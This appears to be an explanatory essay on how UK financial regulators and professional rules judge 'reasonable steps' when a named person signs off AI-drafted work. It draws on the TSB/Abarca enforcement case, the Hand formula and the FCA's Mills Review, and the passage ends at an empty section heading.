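# What counts as reasonable review of AI-generated work when a named person is accountable

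## What personal accountability requires and what checking can mean

A personal accountability regime is a set of rules under which a named individual, not only the organisation, can face a penalty for defective work or poor oversight. Such rules apply to senior managers at banks, lawyers who sign court filings, engineers who seal drawings, partners who sign audit reports and doctors who treat patients. Each takes responsibility through a sign-off, which may be a signature, seal, approval or attestation.

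Lawmakers and professional bodies wrote most of these rules for work that people did, often juniors whom the named person could question. AI tools now produce much of the same work, and a person still has to sign it off. The regimes all require some version of reasonable care, rather than a guarantee that the work is free of error. Courts and regulators are still settling how much checking that involves when AI wrote the draft.

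### Three families of rule

Senior-manager regimes attach responsibility to a job. The UK version, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises firms' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank of England's *Strengthening accountability* states the aim as a stronger link between seniority and accountability. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that the manager answers for. *Diffused accountability*, by the law firm HSF Kramer, groups the UK regime with comparable ones in Singapore and Australia.

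If a firm breaks a rule in one of those parts of the business, the manager is not automatically at fault. According to the PRA's supervisory statement on the regime (2026), the regulator must show that the firm committed a breach, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. The last element is the reasonable steps test. The breach can be minor, although its seriousness affects whether the PRA takes action.

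The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets a regulator impose a penalty of any amount it considers appropriate on a manager who fails the test, and suspend the manager's approval to do the job. A separate section lets the FCA ban someone from regulated work. In *Fenech and Dunne v FCA*, two people challenged the FCA's decisions to impose penalties of £399,817 and £270,646 and to ban both of them from every regulated function. The FCA had already reduced the larger penalty because it accepted that the person would suffer serious financial hardship. That case concerned integrity, which is a graver matter than careless oversight. The Upper Tribunal's *Palmer v FCA* (2017) is more relevant to review, because a director of firms responsible for a network of financial advisers faced a ban and a fine over an alleged failure to manage them with due skill, care and diligence.

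Professional sign-off duties make whoever signs or seals a document responsible for it, and a court or licensing body usually enforces them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. A judge who finds otherwise can order a penalty or make the lawyer pay the other side's costs. American engineers may seal only work that was under their responsible charge, meaning their direct control and personal supervision, and state licensing boards can revoke the licences of those who break this rule. Audit regulators can fine audit partners and bar them from signing audits.

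Negligence is the broadest of the three and requires neither a title nor a signature. A person who suffers a loss can sue whoever owed them a duty of care. To win damages, they must prove that the defendant fell below the standard of care, which is the care the law expects of a competent member of the profession, and that this caused the loss. An employer or insurer usually pays the damages for an employed doctor or engineer, so a negligence claim often costs the individual less than a fine or a lost licence would.

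### What "reasonable" means

Lawyers use "reasonable" in an objective sense, meaning what a competent person would have done, so a sincere belief that one did enough is no defence. The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, a chapter of the regulator's handbook, applies a version of this standard to senior managers. The FCA compares the manager with a competent manager at that time, in that individual's position, with the same role and responsibilities, and in all the circumstances. This comparison allows for the demands of the job but not for the manager's own failings, so a non-executive director may have to do less than an executive. A manager who never learned what the firm's drafting tool does is not excused by that ignorance, because the FCA also considers whether a manager without expertise in an area failed to seek an adequate explanation or, where appropriate, an independent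 expert opinion.

What counts as reasonable also depends on when the work was reviewed. The PRA states that it does not intend to judge with the benefit of hindsight, and it considers what the manager knew or ought to have known. That standard becomes more demanding as warnings accumulate. A lawyer who relied on a chatbot in its first weeks on the market could plausibly claim to be surprised that it had made up a case or source, but that excuse is hardly available in 2026.

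Reasonable care also requires more when the stakes are higher, but it can take cost into account. Under the FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules*, a firm whose strategy takes it into high-risk areas needs a high degree of control and strong monitoring. When an independent reviewer recommends improvements to a firm's systems, the FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* allows the senior manager to carry out a cost-benefit analysis before deciding whether the recommendations are reasonable.

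The PRA gives a careful manager little certainty in advance. It says it offers no safe harbours, meaning steps that would protect a manager whatever happened next. The FCA gives somewhat more certainty, because it undertakes not to act against behaviour that it considers in line with its guidance at the time.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to put this trade-off into symbols comes from American negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide who should bear the loss of the Anna C, a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines before moving other barges nearby. The lines gave way, and the barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near its bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak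 because the barge's attendant, the bargee, had left twenty-one hours before it broke loose.

Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable when

B < P × L

Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft a memo on whether to lend to a haulage company, and a named manager must approve it. Tracing the memo's claims to their sources takes two hours and costs £300. Say that this lowers the chance of a costly error from 3% to 1%, and that such an error would cost £50,000. The expected saving is 0.02 × £50,000, or £1,000. That is more than £300, so the check is due. Redoing the entire memo by hand would cost £3,000 and lower the remaining risk from 1% to 0.2%, an expected saving of only £400, so on these figures nobody has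 to do it. Raise the possible loss to £500,000 and the saving becomes £4,000, at which point redoing the memo is due as well. (P here is the part of the probability that each precaution removes. Hand did not spell out that refinement, but a comparison between precautions needs it.)

Hand put no figures into the formula. He wrote that there could be no general rule about absent bargees, and held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. He left open whether harbour custom should decide the matter at night. Professional custom carries much more weight in English clinical negligence, under the Bolam test. The formula's terms are also hard to measure. Nobody knows the probability of harm (P) for a new AI tool until someone has tested it on similar work, and the size of the loss (L) has no agreed value when the harm is a death or a wrongful imprisonment.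 British financial regulators do not apply the formula, and it is best read as an account of which considerations call for more care and which call for less.

### Delegating the task and keeping the responsibility

Every regime lets the named person hand over at least some of the work. Under the FCA's conduct guidance, senior managers may delegate authority for dealing with an issue or a part of the business, but they "cannot delegate responsibility for it". They need reasonable grounds to believe the delegate has the competence, knowledge, skill and time to do the job. Afterwards they must obtain reports, question them where appropriate and keep up their own understanding of the matter. A manager who accepts an implausible explanation without testing its accuracy breaks the rule.

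A manager who delegates work keeps responsibility for it, but answers for the choice of delegate and the quality of the supervision rather than for every mistake. The FCA does not discipline individuals merely for the acts of others if they delegated and supervised appropriately.

The FCA describes its senior-manager rules as relevant to the safe use of AI. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In November 2026, the FCA reminded firms using these systems that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

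The delegation guidance fits a machine imperfectly, though, because its drafters had in mind individuals, whether in-house staff or outside contractors. Past performance, one of the factors the FCA weighs, carries over well enough because a firm can measure a tool's record, but seniority does not. Explanations are a harder problem. Managers are expected under the guidance to test implausible ones, but a language model's mistakes tend to be written in fluent, orderly prose, so a manager who questions only what looks wrong may miss them.

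### Ways to check a memo

In this version, the haulage memo has five faults. It cites a court judgment that does not exist. It describes the company's existing loan agreement as permitting new borrowing, when the clause permits it only with the first lender's consent. It puts interest cover (profit divided by interest) at 3.1, although the figures on the page, £630,000 and £300,000, give 2.1. It omits a lawsuit against the company that appears in the bank's own file. And it counts the one-time sale of a depot as part of ordinary yearly profit.

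An output check examines one piece of AI output, such as a particular memo. A reviewer can do it in three main ways, with quite different results.

| Fault in the memo | Tracing to source | Redoing the work | Critical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judgment | Found | Found on comparison | Usually missed |
| Misread loan clause | Found | Found | Missed |
| Wrong interest cover | Missed, unless the reviewer recalculates | Found | Found if the reader does the division |
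| Omitted lawsuit | Usually missed | Usually found | Missed, unless the reader thinks to ask |
| Depot sale counted as regular profit | Sometimes found | Usually found | Usually found |

Tracing to source means opening each document the memo cites and comparing it with the memo. The reviewer can find the error in the loan clause this way only by reading the clause. Confirming that the agreement exists is much quicker but would miss the error. Tracing would not reveal the lawsuit, because no sentence in the memo leads to it.

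Redoing the work means answering the lending question again from the file and comparing the two answers. It takes the most effort and is the best of the three at exposing omissions, but the reviewer has to work independently. A reviewer who reads the memo first is likely to follow its outline and may leave out the same lawsuit. Running the file through the same model again is a weak substitute because the second draft can have the same faults as the first.

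In critical reading, an experienced lender reads the memo without consulting any other documents. They will probably object to the depot sale, but they will accept a judgment with a believable name and date. This check is also the most exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence.

Sampling saves labour by applying any of these checks to only some items. If one of the memo's twenty citations is false and the reviewer checks five at random, they have a one in four chance of catching it. If the bank produces 1,000 memos, 20 of them with a serious fault, and reviewers examine 50 at random thoroughly enough to spot any fault, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty memo. The bank learns something about its error rate, but does not know which of the other 950 memos are sound.

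In a system check, staff test the tool by running it on old files for which they know the right answers, counting the errors, and repeating the test when the tool or the work changes. They might learn that it invents a judgment in one memo out of fifty, or that it always counts asset sales as income, which someone reviewing one memo at a time could take months to notice. But the test does not show whether today's memo contains an invented judgment. In his barge case, Hand held that mooring a barge properly does not always excuse leaving it unattended. Similarly, testing a tool well may not always excuse a firm for letting it run unwatched.

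The named person's position limits which kinds of checking are reasonable. A senior manager whose department issues thousands of memos cannot read them all, so reasonable steps will mostly be system checks, sampling and making sure that other people check the output. A lawyer who signs one filing can hardly cite volume as a reason for not reading it.

### The check and the review record

A review record is a document in which someone states that a check took place, but it doesn't reliably show whether one did. Suppose one manager looks up the judgment in the haulage memo, can't find it and has the passage rewritten, but writes none of this down. Another ticks a box marked "reviewed" without opening a single source. If nobody looks into the loan, the second manager's file will look better, even though only the first manager checked the memo.

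A regulator who investigates later has to reconstruct what happened, mostly from records. The PRA includes "critically interrogating" management information, which is a real check, among the steps that may be reasonable. The evidence it may seek includes minutes, responsibility maps, organisation charts, emails, telephone recordings and interviews. The PRA has to prove misconduct, so a missing record does not settle a case against the manager, but few managers would want to rely on that. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a briefing published as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), advises firms to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations of AI use. A firm can act on that advice by checking more carefully or by completing more paperwork.

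A note of which clause the reviewer opened, what was wrong with the memo's account of it and what changed as a result is much better evidence of review than a tick, because it is difficult to write without having done the work. Falsifying a record is also risky. The FCA treats falsifying documents as a breach of the duty to act with integrity, and Hand took the bargee's invented story as evidence that he had no excuse for being away. But these risks depend on an investigator discovering that the record is false, and most review records are never investigated. This leaves the question of when a standard rewards checking and when it rewards only the record.

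## The TSB case: reasonable steps when a manager relies on someone else's assurance

On 18 April 2018 the board of TSB, a British retail bank, received a 972-page memorandum recommending that the bank move its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform that weekend. The platform failed almost as soon as it went live, and in April 2023 the PRA fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, partly over a single paragraph in the review file. AI played no part in the case, but Abarca, like anyone who signs for work they cannot redo, had to decide how far to trust someone else's assurance that the work was sound.

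### How the regime ties a failure to a person

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms must decide in advance who is accountable for what. The PRA's rulebook lists "prescribed responsibilities", and a firm must assign each one to a senior manager. The Bank of England explained when it announced the fine that one of these is the firm's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules. The manager's statement of responsibilities records the assignment, and a management responsibilities map shows how the assignments fit together across the firm.

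These documents matter a good deal in an investigation. According to Taylor Wessing's *Ex-CIO fined for bank IT migration failures* (2023), the PRA considered both of them, along with TSB's register of material risks, when deciding what Abarca was responsible for. They showed that he was responsible for the bank's relationship with its main technology supplier and owned the risk that the migration would disrupt services, which made it hard to argue that someone else was responsible for the problem.

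The PRA can then take action against the manager in two ways. One is under the statutory duty of responsibility, using the three-part test set out in the PRA's supervisory statement. The other is under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which covers the manager's own behaviour and requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business meets regulatory requirements. The two overlap heavily, because under either one the PRA has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. The PRA used Conduct Rule 2 against Abarca.

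Neither route has a checklist. The law firm Doyle Clayton says in *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* that regulators consider record keeping, governance, oversight, scrutiny and challenge, and the management of resources, among other things, and that they look at inaction as much as action. When the PRA later fined Iain Hunter, a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, it took account of his experience and close involvement in the transactions at issue, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* (2024).

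### The migration and the letter

TSB had been running on systems supplied by Lloyds, its former owner. Sabadell, the Spanish bank that bid for TSB in 2015, wanted to move TSB to a British version of the platform it used in Spain. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to design, build, test and then operate the new platform. Abarca had run the Spanish platform before joining TSB. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, four of which it considered critical, and TSB had no contracts with them.

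TSB had warnings. It postponed the move from November 2017 and soon fell behind its replacement plan. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had already gone live on the new platform. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects in these services and that recovery from incidents was too slow. In the same month the chief risk officer reported a concern to the board that TSB still could not understand the risks in SABIS's service, including those from its subcontractors. SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not be able to see enough of them.

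On 5 April 2018, seventeen days before the move, SABIS wrote to Abarca in response to TSB's request for "comfort" that the platform would meet the agreed service levels. SABIS described its testing and said that three of the four critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready. It had asked them only the day before. A few tests remained, and SABIS felt "comfortable" that these would reveal no cause for concern by 19 April. The fourth subcontractor replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system.

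The letter was decent evidence that SABIS expected to be ready, but it could not show that the remaining tests had gone well, because they were unfinished. It also did not show whether SABIS had examined the subcontractors' confirmations or merely collected them. Most of the confirmations carried caveats about unfinished tasks or tests, and TSB did not receive them at the time.

Abarca signed his attestation to the board on 17 April. It was identical to those the other executives had signed, except for an extra paragraph on SABIS. He wrote that SABIS "is prepared" for the move, that it had confirmed it would have done what the contract required by then, and that "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's letter was in an online data room with the rest of the evidence but not in the board's papers, so the directors could not see from their papers that the claim had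 become more certain at each step. The subcontractors had given qualified confirmations, SABIS had turned these into a confident expectation, and Abarca stated it as a present fact.

TSB moved off the Lloyds system over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred intact, but branches, telephone banking, the website and the app all had serious failures, and by then going back was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and lasted until December, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

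### The three failings and the two fines

The PRA found that Abarca failed in three ways. He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability and capacity as problems appeared in the services already running. He did not get enough assurance about whether the readiness work was complete or how SABIS controlled its subcontractors. He vouched for the letter without properly considering whether it needed further investigation or challenge.

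The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. The phrase allows for more than one acceptable way to supervise a supplier, so a manager need not have chosen the best one. But the PRA specifically rejected reliance on the fact that the subcontractors' contracts complied with its outsourcing rules, because the bank's actual oversight also had to meet them. Common ownership of TSB and SABIS did not lower the standard either. The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, or had broken the rules deliberately.

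The Prudential Regulation Authority started with 15% of the £777,356.86 that Abarca earned in the relevant tax year, which gave a fine of £116,600. It made no adjustment for mitigating factors or deterrence. A 30% discount for early settlement reduced the fine to £81,620, or between five and six weeks of that year's income.

TSB had already paid almost 600 times Abarca's fine in December 2022: £48.65 million, of which £18.9 million was the PRA's share and the rest the FCA's. The PRA traced TSB's breach to "undue reliance" on SABIS, so it penalised the bank and Abarca for largely the same fault. The ratio between the fines is a poor guide to how the PRA divided the blame, because it based Abarca's fine on his earnings, not on customers' losses. Whether a fine the size of Abarca's changes how other managers behave is a separate, empirical question.

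### What he should have asked

The notice's criticisms imply several questions to ask about an assurance, though it doesn't list them. Each has a fairly close counterpart for a manager who has received a letter from an AI vendor.

| Gap in the assurance | Question for SABIS | Question for an AI vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote | Have you finished them, and what were the results? | Which version did you test, on what work, and how often was it wrong? |
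| Subcontractors had attached caveats | Did you examine their confirmations or just collect them? | Which of the model developer's claims did you check yourselves? |
| Services already live had gone wrong | Why did testing miss those defects? | Why did the tool fail on these files of ours? |
| The letter was twelve days old at sign-off | Is all of it still true? | What has changed since the test? |

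The law firm Linklaters similarly concludes in *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* that a manager may trust what others say but should also verify it. It advises managers who give a board an assurance to attach the underlying confirmation and check that it supports the assurance. Abarca could easily have attached the letter, and a director might then have noticed the difference between "comfortable" and "prepared".

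More documents would satisfy some of the PRA's criticisms, though, and a manager who wants only to stay out of trouble could read the notice mainly as advice to collect more letters. The PRA faulted Abarca for not requesting an updated letter and for not having SABIS get further formal assurance from its subcontractors. SABIS completed the outstanding tests on 17 April, the day Abarca signed. An updated letter could truthfully have reported this, and the platform would presumably still have failed, because the direct causes were largely problems of configuration, capacity and coding. Abarca would have had a better chance of finding these problems by asking what the tests had covered and having someone at TSB go through the results. The PRA also criticised him for failing to verify whether SABIS had critically assessed its subcontractors' statements, which does call for a real check.

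The PRA gave no general rule for when relying on a supplier's assurance stops being reasonable, and in this case several things were wrong at once. Abarca knew that tests were outstanding, TSB's experience of SABIS had been poor for months, and TSB could not reverse the decision. He also told the board more than SABIS had told him, which would probably have been hard to defend even if everything else had been in order. Relying on SABIS's letter would have been much easier to justify if SABIS had written it after the tests and attached the results, and if the live services had been running well.

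Abarca agreed to the outcome, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The case concerned his own conduct, and the law firm Macfarlanes observed in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that it left open whether a senior manager might be liable for conduct failings by the people below. With AI, the more likely failing is by one of those people, such as a junior reviewer who accepts a bad memo that the manager never sees.

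### A vendor's word about a model

Suppose the bank in the haulage example buys its memo-drafting tool from a software company, which built it on a language model from an AI developer. The software company writes that the tool is accurate and ready for credit work. The bank is now in TSB's position, relying on a supplier that relies on another supplier whose work the bank doesn't see. The reasoning about SABIS applies to the software company's letter with little change. If the software company tested the tool on American consumer loans, the results are weak support for using it on British haulage companies, even if the contract has the right clauses.

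The analogy is weaker for follow-up questions. SABIS had staff who knew which tests were outstanding, and it was contractually responsible for its subcontractors' work. If a manager asks the model whether a court judgment cited in its memo is real, the answer is more model output and may be wrong for the same reason as the memo. The vendor's staff can answer questions, but they may not know why the tool left a lawsuit out of one memo and included a similar one in the next, so the manager will often have to test the tool to find out.

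An assurance about a model can also go out of date, unlike SABIS's, which concerned its readiness for a particular weekend. A vendor may change the underlying model without telling its customers, so a letter that was accurate in March may be out of date by June. The PRA expected TSB to keep reassessing its supplier, including when services went wrong. For an AI tool, the bank would need to reassess after each significant change, which it can do only if the contract requires the vendor to give notice of changes or the bank repeats its own tests often enough to catch unannounced ones.

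An AI buyer can test what it buys more easily than TSB could. TSB's agreements left testing of the platform to SABIS and its subcontractors, and nobody could easily try out a whole bank migration. The bank with the drafting tool can run its own system check on closed loan files whenever it likes. By Hand's reasoning, it is hard to excuse leaving out a precaution that takes so little effort. Abarca could at least say that SABIS knew things about the platform that he did not. A manager who relies on a vendor's accuracy figure when the bank could have measured its own has a weaker excuse, so reasonable steps would probably involve more for that manager than they did in the TSB case.

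### How often managers are penalised for poor oversight

Regulators have rarely taken successful enforcement action against senior managers under the SM&CR. In the regime's first five years or so, the FCA opened 34 investigations and completed one successful enforcement action, according to Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. By April 2022 it had 47 open investigations into senior managers, Macfarlanes reported, and lawyers expected a run of fines. By early 2024, A&O Shearman counted only three successful actions by the FCA or PRA against senior managers for breaching the conduct rules since 2016. Two of them, the PRA's cases against Abarca and Hunter, concerned reasonable steps.

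Hunter's oversight failure was different from Abarca's. Wyelands had breached the limits on a bank's exposure to one borrower or connected group, and had kept poor records. Linklaters, in *New SMCR fine*, puts Hunter's fine at £119,000 and draws a lesson about matching controls to the risks of the business, whereas the Abarca case was about verifying what others confirm. Hunter also undertook not to work in any regulated role. The PRA spared Wyelands a fine because the bank was winding down and short of money.

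The FCA's recent totals are higher, but they cover much more than oversight. In the year to March 2026 the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million, up from 13 individuals the year before, and issued 21 prohibitions, down from 30. It had 218 individuals under investigation at the end of that year. The FCA does not separate poor oversight from dishonesty in these figures, or senior managers from everyone else, so we can't calculate the share for oversight from the totals alone. The fines include those given in January 2026 to two former finance directors of Carillion, a construction group, for their part in misleading statements, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Senior Managers* records.

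Regulators do penalise managers who simply failed to question things, but in the published cases they have more often acted against people who hid something or lied. The July review of recent enforcement in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) described action against four people, three of whom had fraud-related convictions. The fourth, the chief executive of BancTrust, faces a £99,600 fine for allegedly failing to tell the FCA about action by foreign authorities, and has taken the case to the Upper Tribunal. The best-known fine of 2025, on the former Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, was for a lack of openness and integrity towards the FCA, according to Browne Jacobson, another law firm. By contrast, Global Relay reports that the FCA fined Demetrios Hadjigeorgiou of SVS Securities £56,400 and banned him from senior management roles for failing to challenge conflicts of interest and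 an undisclosed 10% markdown on customers' bond redemptions.

### What the 2026 reforms change

The government and the regulators are now cutting the regime's paperwork. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) aims to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability strong. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. Under the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), firms may wait up to six months before submitting an updated statement of responsibilities, and if it has changed several times, they submit only the latest version. They must still keep the full record themselves, and an investigator asking who was in charge of a tool on a given day may need a version that the regulator never received.

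Another change lets a stand-in do a senior job for longer without approval. The firm used to need approval within twelve weeks, but now it only has to apply within that time, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. In return, the Senior Manager Conduct Rules now apply to stand-ins too. The FCA also added guidance on Conduct Rule 2. Simmons & Simmons read it to mean that a manager can break the rule by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm tells the regulator what it should.

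Larger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which ministers introduced in May 2026. It would remove the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators set their own rules on when to require them. It would also let the regulators accept notification of some senior appointments instead of approving them in advance. The bill went from the Lords to the Commons in September and was still there in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

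On 22 October the regulators began consulting on how they would use these powers. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that managers whose appointments a firm only has to notify to them would remain subject to the duty of responsibility and the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, so the standard applied to Abarca would remain in place. The FCA accepts that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed. The regulators expect final rules in the first half of 2027.

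The proposals could matter more for staff below senior management. Firms currently have to certify each year that staff at this level whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them, and the people who check AI-drafted work may well be among them. If formal certification ends, firms will still have to make sure that these staff are competent. A senior manager who relies on one of these reviewers will then no longer have the certificate as evidence, but will still need to know whether the reviewer can spot a bad memo.

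## How financial regulators apply reasonable steps to AI

The UK has no separate accountability rule for AI in finance. A manager whose department uses a language model faces the same reasonable steps test that Abarca faced over a bank migration. During 2026, MPs, the FCA and many lawyers tried to work out what the test requires of that manager.

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, examined the issue in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee concluded in January that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI harms customers, meaning how much evidence a manager needs before trusting a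 tool and how much afterwards.

The committee heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. It also seems to have heard that worry about personal liability was putting some firms off using AI at all. An unclear standard can therefore do harm even if nobody is fined under it, because a cautious manager may reject a tool that would have served customers better.

Eight days after the committee reported, Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive director leading a long-term review of AI, gave a speech to firms testing AI products. In the speech, *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills (2026) asked what reasonable steps look like when a model updates weekly, contains components the firm does not control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrives. He said regulators had built their frameworks for systems that changed occasionally, behaved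 predictably, and for which the firm was clearly responsible.

If the vendor of the bank's memo-drafting tool updates the model every week, the bank will use 52 versions in a year, and an annual system check will cover only one of them. The bank could ask the vendor to freeze the version, but it would temporarily miss improvements and security fixes. Rerunning the closed loan files on every new version would catch an update that made the tool worse at familiar work, but not a new fault with a kind of loan missing from those files, so someone still has to check current memos.

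### Which manager answers for the tool

The regulators told the committee they saw no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which usually covers technology, and the chief risk function, which oversees risk controls. But it doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two. A manager in charge of insurance claims is responsible for how the firm handles claims, whether a person or a model decides them.

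This seems right as a reading of the regime, but it can leave a gap in oversight. The claims manager may know a great deal about claims and very little about models, while the head of technology may know models well but not claims. If a tool starts rejecting valid claims for water damage, the technology team may see a system running normally, and only someone who knows claims would notice that the rejections are wrong. Each manager could then believe that the other was checking. A firm can reduce that risk by writing down who tests the tool's decisions and who can switch it off, but a responsibilities map alone does not ensure that either manager reviews rejected claims.

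### Five roles for the human

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions. Its main device is a scale of five roles that ranks uses of AI by what the human still does. An operator uses AI as a tool, while a collaborator plans and works alongside it. At the consultant stage, the AI recommends and the human guides or decides. (Confusingly, Mills applies "consultant" sometimes to the AI and sometimes to the human.) An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An observer sets limits in advance and monitors what the AI does within them.

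Mills gave examples of each role in risk and compliance work. The checks in the table below are inferences from those examples, not requirements set by Mills or the FCA.

| Human role | Example | What the responsible manager could check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's identity file | Whether a sample of summaries matches the files |
| Collaborator | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case together | Which evidence the investigator verified, and whether a colleague working without the AI agrees |
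| Consultant | AI recommends loans to small firms and underwriters guide the difficult cases | How the tool does on closed files, and how often underwriters overrule it |
| Approver | AI prepares a regulatory return and a senior manager signs it off | Whether staff have traced the figures to the accounts without using the AI |
| Observer | AI monitors customers' outcomes and chooses when to intervene | Daily samples, complaints, the limits on the tool and whether staff can stop it |

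In the first two roles, a person does much of the work and knows the file. The manager faces the old problem of whether staff are competent and careful, which the FCA's delegation guidance handles tolerably well. By the consultant role, the manager also needs to know whether the underwriters are really making the decisions. If they accept 99% of the tool's recommendations, the tool may be very good, or they may have stopped thinking about what it recommends. To find out which, someone would have to reassess some of the accepted loans from the file.

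In Mills's version of the approver example, the AI prepares both the regulatory return and the validation report before a senior manager signs off. The validation report adds little because the same system produced both documents. An AI that misclassified £4 million of loans in the return could easily make the same mistake when validating it. Abarca faced a similar difficulty because the assurance in SABIS's letter relied partly on confirmations that TSB had not examined. A manager in this position would do better to have someone independently reconcile the main totals with the accounts, even if that covers only part of the return.

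Mills acknowledged that the scale reveals little about work that firms automated long ago, because it tracks changes in the human role. A bank that replaces an old automatic loan-scoring program with an AI model hasn't moved along the scale much, because no person was deciding those applications before. The new model may still be harder to test and more likely to change, which a manager would miss by asking only whether the human role had shrunk.

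### Approving and observing

Mills thought the existing regime sound and reported that no firm wanted its accountability model changed. That confidence was strongest where people act as operators, collaborators or consultants. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes the conclusion that the regime continues to work effectively for those roles. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes a passage adding that accountability may become more complex to demonstrate once people only approve or observe.

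Part of the reason is volume. An approver who receives 240 proposed payments in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, with no breaks. They also see the case only as the AI presents it, so they can't see a document it leaves out, just as the reader of the haulage memo couldn't see the lawsuit. Each approval is recorded with a name and a time, which looks like good evidence of review, but the record doesn't show whether the approver read the case or just clicked.

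An observer may make no decisions on individual cases. If a customer complains about a particular action, an investigator can examine the limits someone set months earlier and the monitoring since, but no person considered that customer individually. Mills also pointed to models that change over time and suppliers whose work the firm cannot see. Both make it harder to reconstruct why the system acted as it did.

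Mills wrote that firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes even where a model's behaviour is partly outside their control. That wording is a little stronger than the reasonable steps test, under which a bad outcome alone does not make a manager liable. At the observer stage, the steps to look for become the choice of limits, the design of the monitoring and the manager's response when it showed a problem.

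The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists seven recommendations for the regulator's board. According to Skadden, the third is that the FCA should clarify how the senior managers regime applies when several systems share in a decision, and that firms should show results through continuous monitoring instead of validation at a single point in time. This partly answers Mills's question about weekly updates.

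Monitoring can greatly reduce the number of customers a fault affects. Suppose an AI system decides 500 small claims a day, and an update makes it mishandle 20 of them each day. A review at the end of the month, after 20 working days, would come after 400 bad decisions. If staff instead examine 50 random decisions each day, thoroughly enough to recognise the fault, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one bad decision on the first day. The firm would still have to work out what was wrong and find the other customers affected, but this is much easier with 20 bad decisions than with 400.

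Continuous monitoring can also become mere record keeping. A dashboard that counts claims decided, average handling time and system faults would have shown no problem throughout that month, because none of those measures shows whether a decision was right. Mills recognised this risk in human review, where oversight can weaken if reviewers are overloaded or lack the right information, and wrote that saying a person is "in the loop" will not be enough. Firms will have to specify what the person is supposed to do, what they see, when they can intervene, and how they record and escalate a challenge.

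Those are sensible questions, though a firm could answer most of them in a policy document. A better test is to slip a case with a known error into the approver's queue and see whether they stop it, which a manager can't learn from the policy or the log of approvals.

Slaughter and May reports that Mills would have the FCA develop its own AI as far as the consultant and approver stages but not the observer stage, so that human supervisors keep the key decisions. For firms, Mills expected more automation of actions that are routine and easy to reverse, and human approval or review of riskier matters such as complex complaints and suspected fraud. Reversibility is a good guide to how much human review is needed, because a wrongly declined £40 refund is easy to correct a week later, but a family that loses a house purchase because of a wrong mortgage refusal may never get that house back.

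### The FCA's publications of October and November 2026

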